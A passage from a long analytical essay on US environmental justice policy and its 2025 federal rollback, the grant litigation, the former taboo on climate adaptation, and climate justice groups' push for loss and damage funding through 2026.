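The EPA's managers rejected the auditors' main premise. In 2001 the agency's administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, had reaffirmed its commitment to environmental justice without emphasising minority and low-income people, and the managers now said they were trying to provide it for everyone. The auditors replied that protecting everyone had already been the EPA's job before the 1994 order, so on the managers' reading the order added nothing. This is close to absorption, because the agency had kept the movement's term but dropped the priority it stood for.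 The justice office's budget was about $4.4 million in 2002, less than one percent of the budget of the enforcement division it belonged to.

A second report, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs to Conduct Environmental Justice Reviews of Its Programs* (2006), surveyed senior officials about the reviews the order required. Nine of the 15 respondents had not done any, and 13 said that management had never asked them to. The responses came from only 10 of 23 offices, and the auditors warned against generalising from them. But those 10 included the offices for air, water and solid waste, where such reviews matter most.

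Other assessments are just as critical. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found that none of the agencies it examined had a current, comprehensive assessment of its own environmental justice work. David Konisky, who led an evaluation of federal policy published as *Failed Promises*, concluded in The Conversation that "far too little has been achieved" in twenty years. The inspector general's reports, which deal with procedure, show that many officials never took the first step, but they do not show whether the air in these neighbourhoods got cleaner.

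The order did even less for relations between environmental justice groups and conservation groups. Clinton's instructions applied to agencies and did not require conservation groups to share money or decisions. Two years later, the two sides still had to meet in New Mexico to agree on how to treat each other. The EPA mostly gave community groups small grants. In the 2004 fiscal year, it awarded $3 million to 30 projects under one programme and $423,454 to 17 groups under another.

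### Justice40 and the block grants

In 2015 the EPA launched EJSCREEN, an online map of pollution and demographic data that let anyone look up a neighbourhood. President Joe Biden made a larger expansion with Executive Order 14008, signed on 27 January 2021, which created the Justice40 initiative and required agencies to direct 40 percent of the benefits of federal climate programmes to disadvantaged communities. By the end of his term the initiative covered at least 518 programmes at 19 agencies, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Trump Rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14008 Establishing Justice40 Initiative* (2025). Because the target applied to benefits rather than dollars, an agency first had to decide what counted as a benefit of, say, a new bus line, and who received it.

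Biden's Executive Order 14096, issued on 21 April 2023, extended the duty to more agencies. Each had to send a strategic plan to the White House and consider environmental justice when it reviewed the environmental effects of federal projects. Biden also created an Office of Environmental Justice within the White House.

Both of these were still instructions from a president. Congress took its one large step in the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which set aside about $3 billion for "environmental and climate justice block grants" to community groups, tribes and local governments. Spread evenly over the five fiscal years to September 2026, that is $600 million a year, or about 175 times what the two older programmes had awarded in 2004, before adjusting for inflation. For the first time, environmental justice groups stood to receive enough federal money that it could change who had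 resources.

### The reversal of 2025

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked all three orders within two days.

| Measure | Who created it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Order 12898 (1994) | President Clinton | Trump revoked it on 21 January 2025 with Order 14173 |
| Order 14008, including Justice40 (2021) | President Biden | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 with Order 14148 |
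| Order 14096 (2023) | President Biden | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 with Order 14148 |
| EPA justice offices (from 1992) | The EPA | The EPA put staff on leave in February 2025 and announced the closure in March |
| Block grants (2022) | Congress | The EPA cancelled them in 2025; courts had not settled the matter by October 2026 |

In another order of 20 January, number 14151, Trump told agencies to close, as far as the law allowed, their offices for environmental justice and for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), meaning efforts to recruit and support people from under-represented groups. Agencies also had to report whether anyone had "misleadingly relabeled" such work to protect it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Environmental-Justice-Related Executive Orders* (2025).

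An EPA spokeswoman told reporters that the agency was placing 168 people from its justice and civil-rights office on leave, according to Axios' *Court battles loom as Trump's environmental justice reversal begins*. *Recognition Without Remedy* puts the number at 171 and adds that the agency took EJSCREEN off its website. The new administrator, Lee Zeldin, also objected to who controlled the money. He said in the EPA announcement that environmental justice "sounds good in theory" but had served mainly as an excuse to fund left-wing activists instead of cleaning up pollution.

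Trump could do this in two days because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, while repealing a statute takes a vote in both houses of Congress. The Congressional Research Service points out that Trump's orders did not change the Clean Air Act's requirement that the EPA consider groups at special risk when it reviews national air standards. *Recognition Without Remedy* argues that the movement had won the public argument without securing its aims in law. This is mostly right, though the block grants are an important exception.

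A statute alone is not enough either. Federal civil-rights law had long barred state agencies that receive federal money from discriminating by race. Yet by Trump's first term, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the EPA's civil-rights office had made only one formal finding of discrimination. The finding concerned a 1992 complaint against Michigan's environmental agency, and the EPA withheld no money.

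### The lawsuits over the grants

In June 2025, a federal judge in Maryland ruled in *Green & Healthy Homes Initiative, Inc. v. EPA* that the agency had unlawfully cancelled $180 million in block grants to three organisations that were to pass the money on to smaller groups. Congress had written that the EPA "shall use" the money for grants that benefit disadvantaged communities, and the judge called this language "specific, and mandatory".

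A case in South Carolina over the whole programme has been slower. Eleven non-profits and six cities, including Baltimore and San Diego, are suing. In January 2026 an appeals court threw out their early victories on the ground that the claims were contract disputes, which belong in a different court. On 11 June Judge Richard Gergel ruled that the EPA had broken the law by ending a programme that Congress wanted kept open through September 2026. He cancelled the termination but thought it impractical to order an immediate restart, according to *Federal Judge Orders EPA to Administer Environmental Justice Grants* (Dalban, 2026). EPA officials concluded that they did not have to do anything. On 22 July Gergel ordered them to restart the programme.

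The agency replied that it could not. A senior official told the court that the EPA lacked the staff and money and had eliminated its environmental justice offices, according to States Newsroom's *Courts rule Trump administration can't cancel $22B in climate grants* (2026). The administration had used orders, which needed no vote, to remove the people who would have carried out an Act of Congress, and it now gave their absence as a reason for not carrying it out. Gergel was not persuaded, but on 20 August two of three appeals judges suspended his order until they could decide the EPA's appeal (Clark, *Appeals court sides with EPA on climate grant pause*, 2026).

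In early September, the plaintiffs asked Gergel to preserve the money during the appeal. The grants' deadline passed on 30 September. On 21 October, Jones (2026), in *Environmental Justice Grants Face Legal Test*, still described the case as unsettled and said it was unclear whether the money could reach anyone after the deadline.

A second suit, a class action in Washington for all the grant recipients, depends on whether their money was "unobligated", meaning that the EPA had not yet legally committed it to anyone. Congress took back the programme's unobligated money in 2025. The government says this ended the dispute, while the recipients say the EPA had already committed the funds. A trial judge dismissed the suit in August 2025. An appeals court revived it on 21 July 2026 and told the judge to decide first whether there was still a dispute to resolve, according to the Climate Litigation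 Database's *Appalachian Voices v. EPA* (2025).

The statute therefore gave communities a case that the 1994 order could not have given them, but most have gained little from it. In Jackson, Mississippi, a majority-Black city with a long-running water crisis, a local group won a $20 million grant for a shelter with its own well and electricity supply. The EPA cancelled the grant before paying any of it, according to Mother Jones' *Trump ordered to release billions in resilience grants for disadvantaged communities* (2026).

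### States and cities

States run many of the federal pollution programmes and can pass their own laws, so Trump's orders did not reach all environmental justice policy. *Environmental Justice Lives On in Local Communities Despite Federal Rollbacks* (Young, Curran and Walker, 2026) describes cities, states and tribal nations that continue the work through planning and changes to how they issue permits. In 2026 the movement in Illinois won a years-long fight over state legislation, Inside Climate News reported in June. These gains depend on where people live, as protection under the 1994 order did. Local governments also lack the money to replace the federal grants easily, which is one reason six cities went to court for them.

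### How the large groups responded

In 2019, the large environmental groups promised to support environmental justice, at little risk to themselves. After January 2025, that support could lose them donors, grants and the government's goodwill.

Some environmental groups defended environmental justice at once. The EDF had not signed the 2019 platform, but its senior vice president for justice and equity, Margot Brown, called the closures part of a "reckless strategy" that would help polluters. The head of the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, said he would sue. Making a statement takes little effort, but Brown's job title suggests that the EDF had given the subject a senior post, which is closer to what the organisers of 1990 had asked for.

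Lawsuits are better evidence because they take years of paid work. The Progressive argued in August 2026 that the large national organisations, "such as Greenpeace or the Sierra Club", were not the main leaders of the legal resistance, and credited lawyers who work directly with tribes and poor communities. The Washington case partly supports this, since the recipients' lawyers come from the Public Rights Project, Lawyers for Good Government, Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, and not from the Sierra Club, the NRDC or the EDF. But Earthjustice, once the Sierra Club's legal arm, is also a large national organisation, so the contrast is less sharp than The Progressive suggests.

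Another established group, the Conservation Law Foundation, helped win a related case in September 2026 over $7 billion for solar power in lower-income households. Its vice president for environmental justice spoke for the group afterwards in Boston 25 News' *Judge rules EPA illegally terminated $7 billion solar program*. In all these cases the two sides' interests overlapped, because the money would also have reduced carbon emissions. The suits show that environmental lawyers and community groups can work together against a common opponent, but they are weaker evidence of what the lawyers would do for a community whose demands did not also help the climate.

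Olson, Fowler, Wald and Cordes (2026), in *Six ways advocates and organizations can practice solidarity for environmental justice*, also wrote that environmental groups were under pressure to give up their commitments to racial justice. The director of a small group in southern California told them that a longtime volunteer had urged her to stop talking about the group's DEI work. She had not done so, but she knew of other organisations that had removed such work from their websites. Her report of these removals is second-hand, and the article's opening account names none of the organisations. The account also concerns DEI more than pollution in poor neighbourhoods.

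Environmental justice and DEI had become hard to separate. In Social Policy's *When the Bear Eats You*, a co-founder of the Anthropocene Alliance, a coalition of more than 430 communities facing floods and pollution, recalls that mainstream environmental organisations first watched the environmental justice movement "mostly from the sidelines". He thinks the movement was later assimilated into DEI, took on its specialised vocabulary, and now needs a larger and more diverse popular base. Trump's order put the two under one heading, so a conservation group that wanted to avoid attention had a reason to drop both. Some groups may have dropped only the words, which is the opposite of absorption. For example, a group might delete a web page about diversity but keep suing over a refinery in a poor neighbourhood.

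## The taboo on adaptation in climate advocacy

Piper cited climate research as a field where people who study present harms get along with people who study future ones. Climate advocates were more divided. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, many advocates of mitigation (cutting greenhouse gas emissions) avoided or opposed talk of adaptation (adjusting to the climate change that happens anyway, for example with sea walls, hardier crops and heatwave warnings). Most people in this dispute agreed that warming was real and dangerous, so the case shows how sharply allies can disagree even when they accept the same basic science.

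### How adaptation fell out of favour

Adaptation was a respectable idea at first. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed it in a 1980 letter to the US National Academy of Sciences (Oreskes, Stainforth and Smith, 2010, *Adaptation to Global Warming*). A committee took up the question soon afterwards and concluded that nobody yet knew whether adapting would cost more than cutting emissions.

Attitudes to adaptation changed in the 1990s. *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008) says that Gore, who became the best-known American politician to campaign on the climate, opposed adaptation in his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*. Gore later said he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention".

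The word "taboo" comes from *Climate change 2007: Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a Nature article by Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007), four policy scholars at American and British universities. They wrote that advocates of emissions cuts treated adaptation "with the same distaste as the religious right reserves for sex education in schools", because each seemed to encourage the behaviour its opponents wanted to stop. Daniel Sarewitz, one of the four, said in ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming* that people had portrayed adaptation as "selling out". The four wanted governments to put at least as much effort and money into adaptation as into cuts.

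This was a frame dispute in Benford's sense. Advocates of emission cuts saw a pollution problem and regarded every sea wall as a cost of failing to stop the pollution. Sarewitz and his colleagues saw people who were already too poor and too exposed to cope with the weather, and who would remain so if emission cuts were the only response.

### The convention's definition of climate change

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which governments still negotiate, defines climate change as only the change people cause by altering the composition of the atmosphere, beyond natural variability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses the science, counts any change in climate over time, whatever the cause. In *Misdefining ‘‘climate change’’*, Pielke (2005) updated a critique he first published in 1998 and argued that the narrower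 definition created a "built-in bias against adaptation".

He asks his students to imagine a world in which the sun has grown slightly stronger and causes exactly the warming and damage that fossil fuels cause in ours. A family on the coast would need the same storm-proof house and insurance in both worlds. But the sun's warming would not count as climate change under the convention.

The definition mattered in practice when a poor country applied for money. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which financed projects under the convention, could pay only for the part of a project that corresponded to the extra harm from human-caused climate change. If a project costs C, and climate change accounts for a share s of the harm it prevents, the grant is

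G = s × C.

If flood defences cost $10 million and climate change accounts for a tenth of the expected flooding, the Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays $1 million and the government has to find the other $9 million elsewhere. The government also has to work out the one-tenth share, which is very hard to do for a particular river. After the UN climate conference in Buenos Aires in December 2004, the International Institute for Sustainable Development, which reports on the talks, concluded that these two requirements made the fund for the least developed countries "in practice, almost inaccessible". A GEF project director admitted that projects with several benefits were harder to approve, because each department wanted its own revisions.

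Pielke blamed the definition for this. But the rich countries that paid into the funds also benefited from a rule that limited what they paid, so they might have found another way to limit it under a broader definition. Either way, the rule held back adaptation even when the officials applying it did not oppose the idea.

### Why advocates resisted

Gore's explanation is the most direct evidence that advocates feared adaptation would weaken the case for emissions cuts. Others gave the same reason. *LA Times on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008) quotes a Los Angeles Times report in which scientists warned that the call to adapt could become a "potentially dangerous excuse to delay". Oreskes and her co-authors argued that attention and resources are limited, so people can easily take a plea for more adaptation as a plea for less mitigation.

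Pielke thought this was like saying that healthy eating undercuts support for research on heart surgery. One of his readers replied that cutting emissions is the healthy diet and adaptation is the surgery, and that people are less likely to change their habits if they think a surgeon can repair the damage. Psychologists have since tested that idea in experiments. Eco-Business' *Five charts which explain the ‘gap’ in finance for climate adaptation* reports that rich countries have raised more for cutting emissions than for adaptation, though nobody knows how much emissions cuts would have received without adaptation.

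A second reason was that opponents of deep emissions cuts used adaptation as an argument against them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, promoted it as the better choice. Bjørn Lomborg claimed in 2001 that radical cuts would cost far more than adapting, and the former British finance minister Nigel Lawson called adaptation "far and away the most cost effective approach" in 2006. But Gore had published his objection nine years before Lomborg's book, so these writers reinforced the resistance rather than starting it.

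They also made it harder for anyone to support both policies without being misunderstood. The Los Angeles Times reported that Pielke's research had led him to believe it was cheaper and more effective to adapt to warming than to fight it. Pielke rejected this and said he strongly supported both. When Oreskes asked the reporter about it two years later, he stood by his description.

A third possible reason, suspicion of the people who proposed adaptation, has less evidence behind it. Pielke called himself and like-minded scholars "nonskeptical heretics" because they accepted the IPCC's science but rejected common assumptions about policy, and he complained of the "abuse" they received. But he was a party to the quarrel, and his critics' published objections are mostly about the effect of his argument. Oreskes and her colleagues agreed with him that societies should become more resilient, and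 they quoted his denial that he wanted to abandon emissions cuts.

An exchange in the comments on Pielke's blog post also supports this. Jonathan Gilligan, a scientist who had moved into policy work, first took the newspaper to mean that Pielke would give up on mitigation. After Pielke corrected him, they agreed that adaptation was the main answer to climate hazards over the next 50 years and that emissions cuts were needed to guard against larger dangers later. They still disagreed about how urgently to start cutting. One exchange is weak evidence, but Gilligan would probably have kept objecting after the correction if he had distrusted Pielke himself.

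### Whether "taboo" is the right word

Oreskes and her colleagues gave several reasons for putting emissions cuts first. The less the world mitigates, the more it has to adapt, and the more likely it is to face changes that nobody can adapt to. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, made the same point: "You can't adapt to melting the Greenland ice sheet." Planners also did not know what to prepare for. Across much of North America, the 21 climate models behind the IPCC's 2007 rainfall maps gave conflicting projections of whether summers would become wetter or drier. Adaptation was never strictly forbidden as a subject, though, because governments had acknowledged in the 1992 climate convention that some of it would be necessary.

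On the other side, Pielke argued that cuts do little about many of the harms that campaigners cite to justify them. He quoted a calculation about malaria by Indur Goklany, an official at the US Department of the Interior. Even without climate change, the number of people at risk was expected to double between 1990 and the 2080s, to 8,820 million. Unchecked warming would add at most 323 million. Stopping all further warming would therefore reduce the number at risk by no more than

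323 / (8,820 + 323) ≈ 3.5 percent.

The figure is for people at risk, not deaths, and it covers one disease. Still, a campaigner who cares about malaria in the coming decades should want clinics and mosquito nets whatever happens to emissions.

These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because Schneider was worried about irreversible change on a very large scale and Pielke about disasters and disease within a lifetime. The gap in the forecasts is also less of an obstacle than Oreskes and her colleagues suggest, since a town can prepare for the floods it already has without knowing how much worse they will get. It was reasonable to give emissions cuts priority, but Gore also opposed adaptation, which that priority did not require, so "taboo" describes his position better than the convention's.

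### Who stood where

The least developed countries and small island states pressed for adaptation money. In rich countries, policy scholars, opponents of emissions cuts, and a few environmentalists supported them. Many northern environmental groups opposed them, although the evidence about these groups is less specific than the word "taboo" implies. The Economist wrote in 2008 that "greens" had long compared adaptation to putting out a fire on the *Titanic*, which was desirable but less important than changing course. That sentence names no organisation and describes a low priority more than a prohibition.

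In rich countries, the writers who argued about adaptation did not divide by demographic group or status. Oreskes and Pielke, who disagreed about strategy, were professors in California and Colorado, and both had co-authors at British universities. They had similar credentials and similar access to journals and newspapers.

The divide between poor countries and northern advocates followed nationality and wealth. It also followed interest, since people without sea walls or crop insurance have the most to gain from adaptation, and status, since poor countries had little control over the funds. But nationality did not determine people's opinions. "Lifting the taboo on adaptation", the Nature article, took the poor countries' side and came from academics at some of the world's richest universities.

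### How the resistance ended

Governments acted on adaptation before many advocates did. At Marrakesh in 2001, they agreed to set up three funds that could pay for it, including the fund for the least developed countries that proved hard to use. Disasters then struck rich countries too. The IPCC (2007) attributed the damage and deaths from the European heatwave of 2003 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005 "in large measure" to too little preparation. It added that research on adaptation was less developed than research on mitigation.

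In September 2008 The Economist quoted Gore as saying of adaptation, "I've changed my mind," because "poor countries are vulnerable and need our help". By 2010 even Oreskes and her colleagues, who argued that emissions cuts should take priority, thought most people in climate science and policy took it as given that both cuts and adaptation were needed.

Visible damage probably contributed to this change, since Katrina and the heatwave made it hard to treat adaptation as something for later. But the Marrakesh funds came before both disasters, and Gore mentioned poor countries, not New Orleans. Emissions had also kept rising, which made more of the warming unavoidable. Gore's change of mind counts somewhat against the identity explanation, because he accepted the other side's point while he was still the movement's most prominent leader. But he is one person, and environmental groups left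 no comparable public record of when or why they changed their minds.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 gave adaptation a formal place in the treaty system. Governments set a global goal in Article 7 of strengthening resilience and reducing vulnerability, and rich countries agreed in Article 9 to aim for a "balance" between money for adaptation and money for emissions cuts. Northern environmental groups now join poor countries in demanding adaptation money. Greenpeace's *Action needed as UNEP adaptation report exposes climate finance injustice* (2026) called on governments to provide more of it. Yamide Dagnet of the NRDC called the current amount "woefully inadequate" in allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft*.

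### Promises and money

By 2025, 172 of 197 countries had a national adaptation plan, strategy or policy, according to IISD, but developing countries receive far less funding for adaptation than they need. The 2026 edition of the UN Environment Programme's annual Adaptation Gap Report puts their needs at about $305 billion a year by 2035, according to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). International public funding was between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024, roughly a tenth of that, and had grown by only about $1 billion in a year.

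Loans made up 55 percent of adaptation funding in 2024, and about half of the lending was on commercial terms, according to Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026). Funding for the poorest countries and small islands was higher than in 2019 but had fallen since 2022.

UNEP examined 111 investments by 13 funds and found only 15 with a strong adaptation rationale, according to Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* (2026). In another 75, resilience was a secondary benefit. Some of the investments without a strong rationale may be ordinary aid relabeled as adaptation, and some may reflect Pielke's point that adaptation is hard to separate from development.

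Governments have responded with larger targets. At Glasgow in 2021 they promised to double the 2019 level to about $40 billion by 2025, which UNEP thinks they may still have achieved. At COP30, the UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, they called for tripling the money by 2035 but did not agree on a baseline. Tripling the $28.2 billion that rich countries gave in 2024 would yield about $85 billion, and tripling the Glasgow target would yield $120 billion. UNEP projects the same range if the tripling succeeds. Even $120 billion would cover only 29 percent of the needs, which inflation will have raised to about $420 billion by 2035.

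The baseline came up again at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted a baseline and a way to track progress. Developed countries proposed having no text on adaptation finance at all, according to Hong's *Parties clash over adaptation finance re* (2026), published by an advocacy network that sides with developing countries. A draft of 16 November called for at least $120 billion a year by 2035 (WAM, *COP31*, 2026), but a later draft left the figure out. The conference ended without a baseline. The Belém goal still stands, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), but governments have no agreed way to tell whether they are meeting it.

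The overall agreement, the proposed Antalya Pact, failed because of mitigation. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a text that did not mention fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU and says that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on adaptation money. Panama and the Marshall Islands sided with the EU, so the dispute did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones, though it looks like the old conflict between emissions cuts and adaptation. The pact's failure also did little harm to adaptation, because its drafters had already removed the $120 billion.

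Governments did adopt separate decisions on adaptation. They agreed to improve the indicators for measuring progress, and the Adaptation Fund will serve only the Paris Agreement, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. But they pledged only about $50 million to the fund, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). The fund needs at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029, or $300 million a year, so the pledges would cover about two months.

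Rich governments have therefore come close to absorption, adopting the language of adaptation while withholding most of the money. Environmental groups no longer oppose adaptation, but the funding shortfall remains, so the taboo can explain only part of it. In 2008 Gilligan asked Pielke whether a world unwilling to cut emissions would be any more willing to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on helping the poorest countries adapt. Pielke replied that slow progress was a reason to design better policies, but the funding record so far supports Gilligan's doubt.

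## Climate justice groups, mainstream climate organisations and loss and damage

Adaptation, such as building sea walls or improving irrigation, cannot prevent all the harm from a warmer climate. Negotiators call the harm it cannot prevent, such as the loss of an island or of farmland ruined by salt water, loss and damage. In the 2000s, climate campaigners disagreed about several things, including whether rich countries should pay for loss and damage. Payment later became the demand on which most of them agreed.

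Large organisations such as Greenpeace and WWF lobbied governments at the UN climate talks through the Climate Action Network (CAN), founded in 1989. A newer camp formed between 2002 and 2007 and called its cause climate justice.

### How the second camp formed

In June 2002 activists in Bali, Indonesia, drafted a set of climate justice principles during the last preparatory talks for that year's Earth Summit in Johannesburg. They modelled them on the 1991 principles of the American environmental justice movement, according to CorpWatch's *Bali Principles of Climate Justice* (2002). The 13 endorsers included the Southwest Network for Environmental and Economic Justice, whose organisers had written to Greenpeace and other groups in May 1990. Greenpeace International and Friends of the Earth International also endorsed the principles, so the climate justice groups had allies among established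 environmental organisations from the start.

Three of the 27 principles are about debt. The drafters argued that industrialised governments and multinational companies had used up the planet's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, and so owed an "ecological debt" to everyone else. They wanted fossil fuel companies to be strictly liable for the harm, meaning the companies should pay even if no one could prove they had been careless. They also wanted victims to receive full compensation for lost land and livelihoods.

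The drafters were less strict about carbon trading. They called market mechanisms "false solutions" in the preamble, but accepted in principle 13 that trading might be allowed if it was democratically accountable, ecologically sustainable and socially just. Two years later, about 20 activists met in Durban, South Africa, according to Global Justice Ecology Project's *Celebrating our 20th Anniversary*. Their declaration of 10 October 2004, reprinted in full in Climate & Capitalism's *Climate Justice Now! The Durban Declaration on Carbon Trading* (2007), rejects carbon trading outright.

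The Durban group's main target was the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that let rich countries and their companies pay for emissions cuts in poor countries and count the cuts as their own. Suppose a European factory pays for a tree plantation that should absorb 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and in return emits 100 tonnes above its limit. If nobody would have planted the trees without the payment, they offset the factory's extra emissions. But if a timber company would have planted half of them anyway, 50 extra tonnes stay in the air. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the payment, so the signatories said that no one could verify the scheme's emissions cuts.

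Better accounting might answer that objection, but it would not resolve the signatories' other objections. Plantations took land and water from people already living there. Governments also planned to give the largest polluters free permits worth billions of dollars, which the signatories saw as turning the atmosphere into corporate property.

The new camp became a formal network in December 2007, when some 30 organisations, including Friends of the Earth International and the peasant movement La Vía Campesina, founded Climate Justice Now! at the UN climate conference in Bali (World Rainforest Movement, *Coalition created to intensify actions to prevent and respond to climate change*). In their founding statement, they called for lower consumption, leaving fossil fuels in the ground, and "huge financial transfers from North to South" (Climate Justice Now!, 2007). The next year, the network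 agreed on a short statement of unity and opened membership to any organisation that supported it (Carbon Trade Watch, *Climate Justice Now! statement*, 2008). It later grew to several hundred members.

### Markets, debt and the use of lobbying

The camps could judge the outcome of the same negotiations differently. At the end of the Bali conference, its president, the Indonesian environment minister, announced a "real breakthrough". Petermann reports in *Climate Change Negotiations* that many social movements and indigenous peoples there saw a step backward, because governments had abandoned firm targets for cutting emissions and strengthened carbon trading.

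CAN's members mostly tried to make carbon markets stricter, while the climate justice groups wanted to abolish them. This was the same dispute as in California, but at the international level. Someone who thinks companies will cheat, or that nobody should be able to buy a right to pollute, has no reason to spend years improving a market's rules.

The second disagreement was about historical responsibility. A campaigner who wants the fastest fall in emissions has to ask for cuts from every large emitter, including China and India. Climate Justice Now! complained that rich countries were putting "unjustifiable pressure" on southern governments to cut emissions while failing to make deep cuts themselves. On this view, payments to poor countries were an overdue debt and should not depend on what those countries promised in return.

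The camps also disagreed about tactics. CAN's influence came from expertise and access to delegates. The founders of Climate Justice Now! attended the talks too, but promised to continue their struggle "on the ground and in the streets". This division partly followed differences in status, since lobbying favours organisations that can afford policy staff and two weeks of hotel rooms. Nationality explains less of it, since at least five of the 19 initial signatories in Durban were based in North America, Britain or the European Union, and CAN had members in many poor countries.

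### Copenhagen, 2009

The differences became public at the UN conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, where governments hoped to agree on a new treaty. CAN's members campaigned for a fair, ambitious and binding deal, while many in the climate justice camp expected a bad deal and wanted to deny it legitimacy. Members of both camps joined a march of tens of thousands on 12 December. Four days later, protesters tried to reach the conference centre to hold a people's assembly in its grounds, and some accredited delegates walked out to join them. Police used batons and pepper spray to stop the two groups from meeting.

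That same day, conference staff kept the Friends of the Earth delegation out of the building although its members were accredited. Jennifer Hadden, a political scientist who mapped the contacts among the organisations at Copenhagen, found two clusters with few ties between them.

The conference produced only a short political accord without binding targets. This failure weakened the case for relying on lobbying, but it did not prove that protest worked better. The failure also left both camps facing more warming, and therefore more harm that no one could adapt to.

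### How loss and damage became a common demand

Small island states had asked for payment long before the campaigners split. In 1991, during the negotiations over the UN climate convention, Vanuatu proposed an international insurance pool on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States. Industrialised countries would pay into the pool according to their wealth and emissions, and low-lying countries could claim from it for damage from rising seas. Those who caused the risk would have paid the premiums, instead of those facing it as in ordinary insurance. The other governments did not accept the plan, and the convention mentions insurance only briefly.

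At the Warsaw conference in November 2013, governments created the Warsaw International Mechanism to study loss and damage and coordinate responses, but they gave it no fund for victims.

Large mainstream groups had taken up the demand by then. In 2012 WWF joined the aid charities ActionAid and CARE in calling for an international framework on loss and damage. At Warsaw, Greenpeace, WWF and Oxfam walked out of the talks alongside Friends of the Earth and climate justice groups from the Philippines, Bolivia and Africa, partly over loss and damage. Joint protests like this had been hard to organise at Copenhagen.

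Typhoon Haiyan, which killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines a few days before the Warsaw conference opened, added to the anger at the conference, but WWF had joined the call a year earlier. The failure at Copenhagen and the involvement of aid charities are more likely reasons for the mainstream groups' change of position. Emissions were still rising, so even a group that cared only about the climate now had to explain what should happen to the places that emissions cuts would come too late to save. ActionAid and CARE worked with people in those places and belonged to the same network as the conservation groups. This explanation rests mostly on the order of events, because the organisations have published little about their internal debates.

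The Paris Agreement of 2015 gave loss and damage its own article. Many rich governments feared liability most, and the accompanying decision removed that threat by stating that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". The clause excluded the claim in the Bali Principles that victims had a right to compensation. It may also have made it easier for mainstream groups to support a loss and damage fund, since they could now do so without asking any government to admit guilt.

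Developing countries won the loss and damage fund at Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, in 2022. UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage* describes its official purpose as assisting particularly vulnerable countries in "responding to" loss and damage. In Dubai the next year, governments urged developed countries to provide support and encouraged others to do so voluntarily, but set no amount that anyone had to pay.

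### The money by November 2026

Countries pledged about $700 million at Dubai, less than 0.2 percent of the estimated yearly need, according to the Lowy Institute. New money then nearly stopped, and in 2025 Iceland, Japan, Latvia and Luxembourg together added $16 million, according to Climate Funds Update (2026).

A pledge helps a country only after the donor has signed an agreement and paid the fund, and the fund has paid the country. Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million* gives total pledges of $822 million as of March 2026. Palmuu (2026), in *Loss & Damage Fund*, reports that on 7 July donors had yet to sign agreements for $196.6 million of their pledges, and had signed agreements for another $128.3 million but not yet paid it. Subtracting these amounts in turn from the total gives the third and fourth rows below.

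| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Requests from 119 developing countries | $2.8 billion |
| Pledges from 27 countries | $822 million |
| Signed agreements | about $625 million |
| Payments into the fund | about $497 million |
| Reserve for the first round of grants | $342 million |
| Separate reserve for Nepal | $20 million |
| Payments to developing countries | none |

The fund's first round received 176 applications, according to its secretariat (FRLD, 2026). In July the fund's board increased the round's budget from $250 million to $342 million, which would cover about 12 percent of the requests. Only four projects, in Jamaica, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Haiti, were ready for a decision, and the board postponed all four decisions until December.

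ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026) explains why even a critic could understand the delay. The four projects would have taken just over $80 million, about a third of the original amount, because they were first in the queue. Ali Tauqeer Sheikh, a board member from Pakistan, said almost 100 applications had arrived on the last day, according to Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026). If the board had approved the first four, it might have had nothing left for better projects it had not yet read.

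Nepal tested whether the fund could act faster. In August 2026 ice and rock fell from a glacier and caused floods that left at least 1,451 people dead and 5,745 missing, according to Down To Earth's *Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million for Nepal floods* (2026). Nepal asked for special treatment on 31 August. The board held its first emergency meeting some seven weeks later and provisionally reserved $20 million, the most that one project can receive, plus $1.6 million for fees. The government puts the cost of recovery at $4.77 billion, so the grant would cover

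20 / 4,770 ≈ 0.4 percent.

Nepal still had to submit a full application for the December meeting. Shortly before COP31 in Antalya, the fund had not paid any country, according to AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026).

Contributions do not follow historical responsibility either. The largest contributor that Hindustan Times lists is the United Arab Emirates, with $100 million. The climate convention classes it as a developing country, so it had no obligation to pay.

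### Campaigners and governments after the fund

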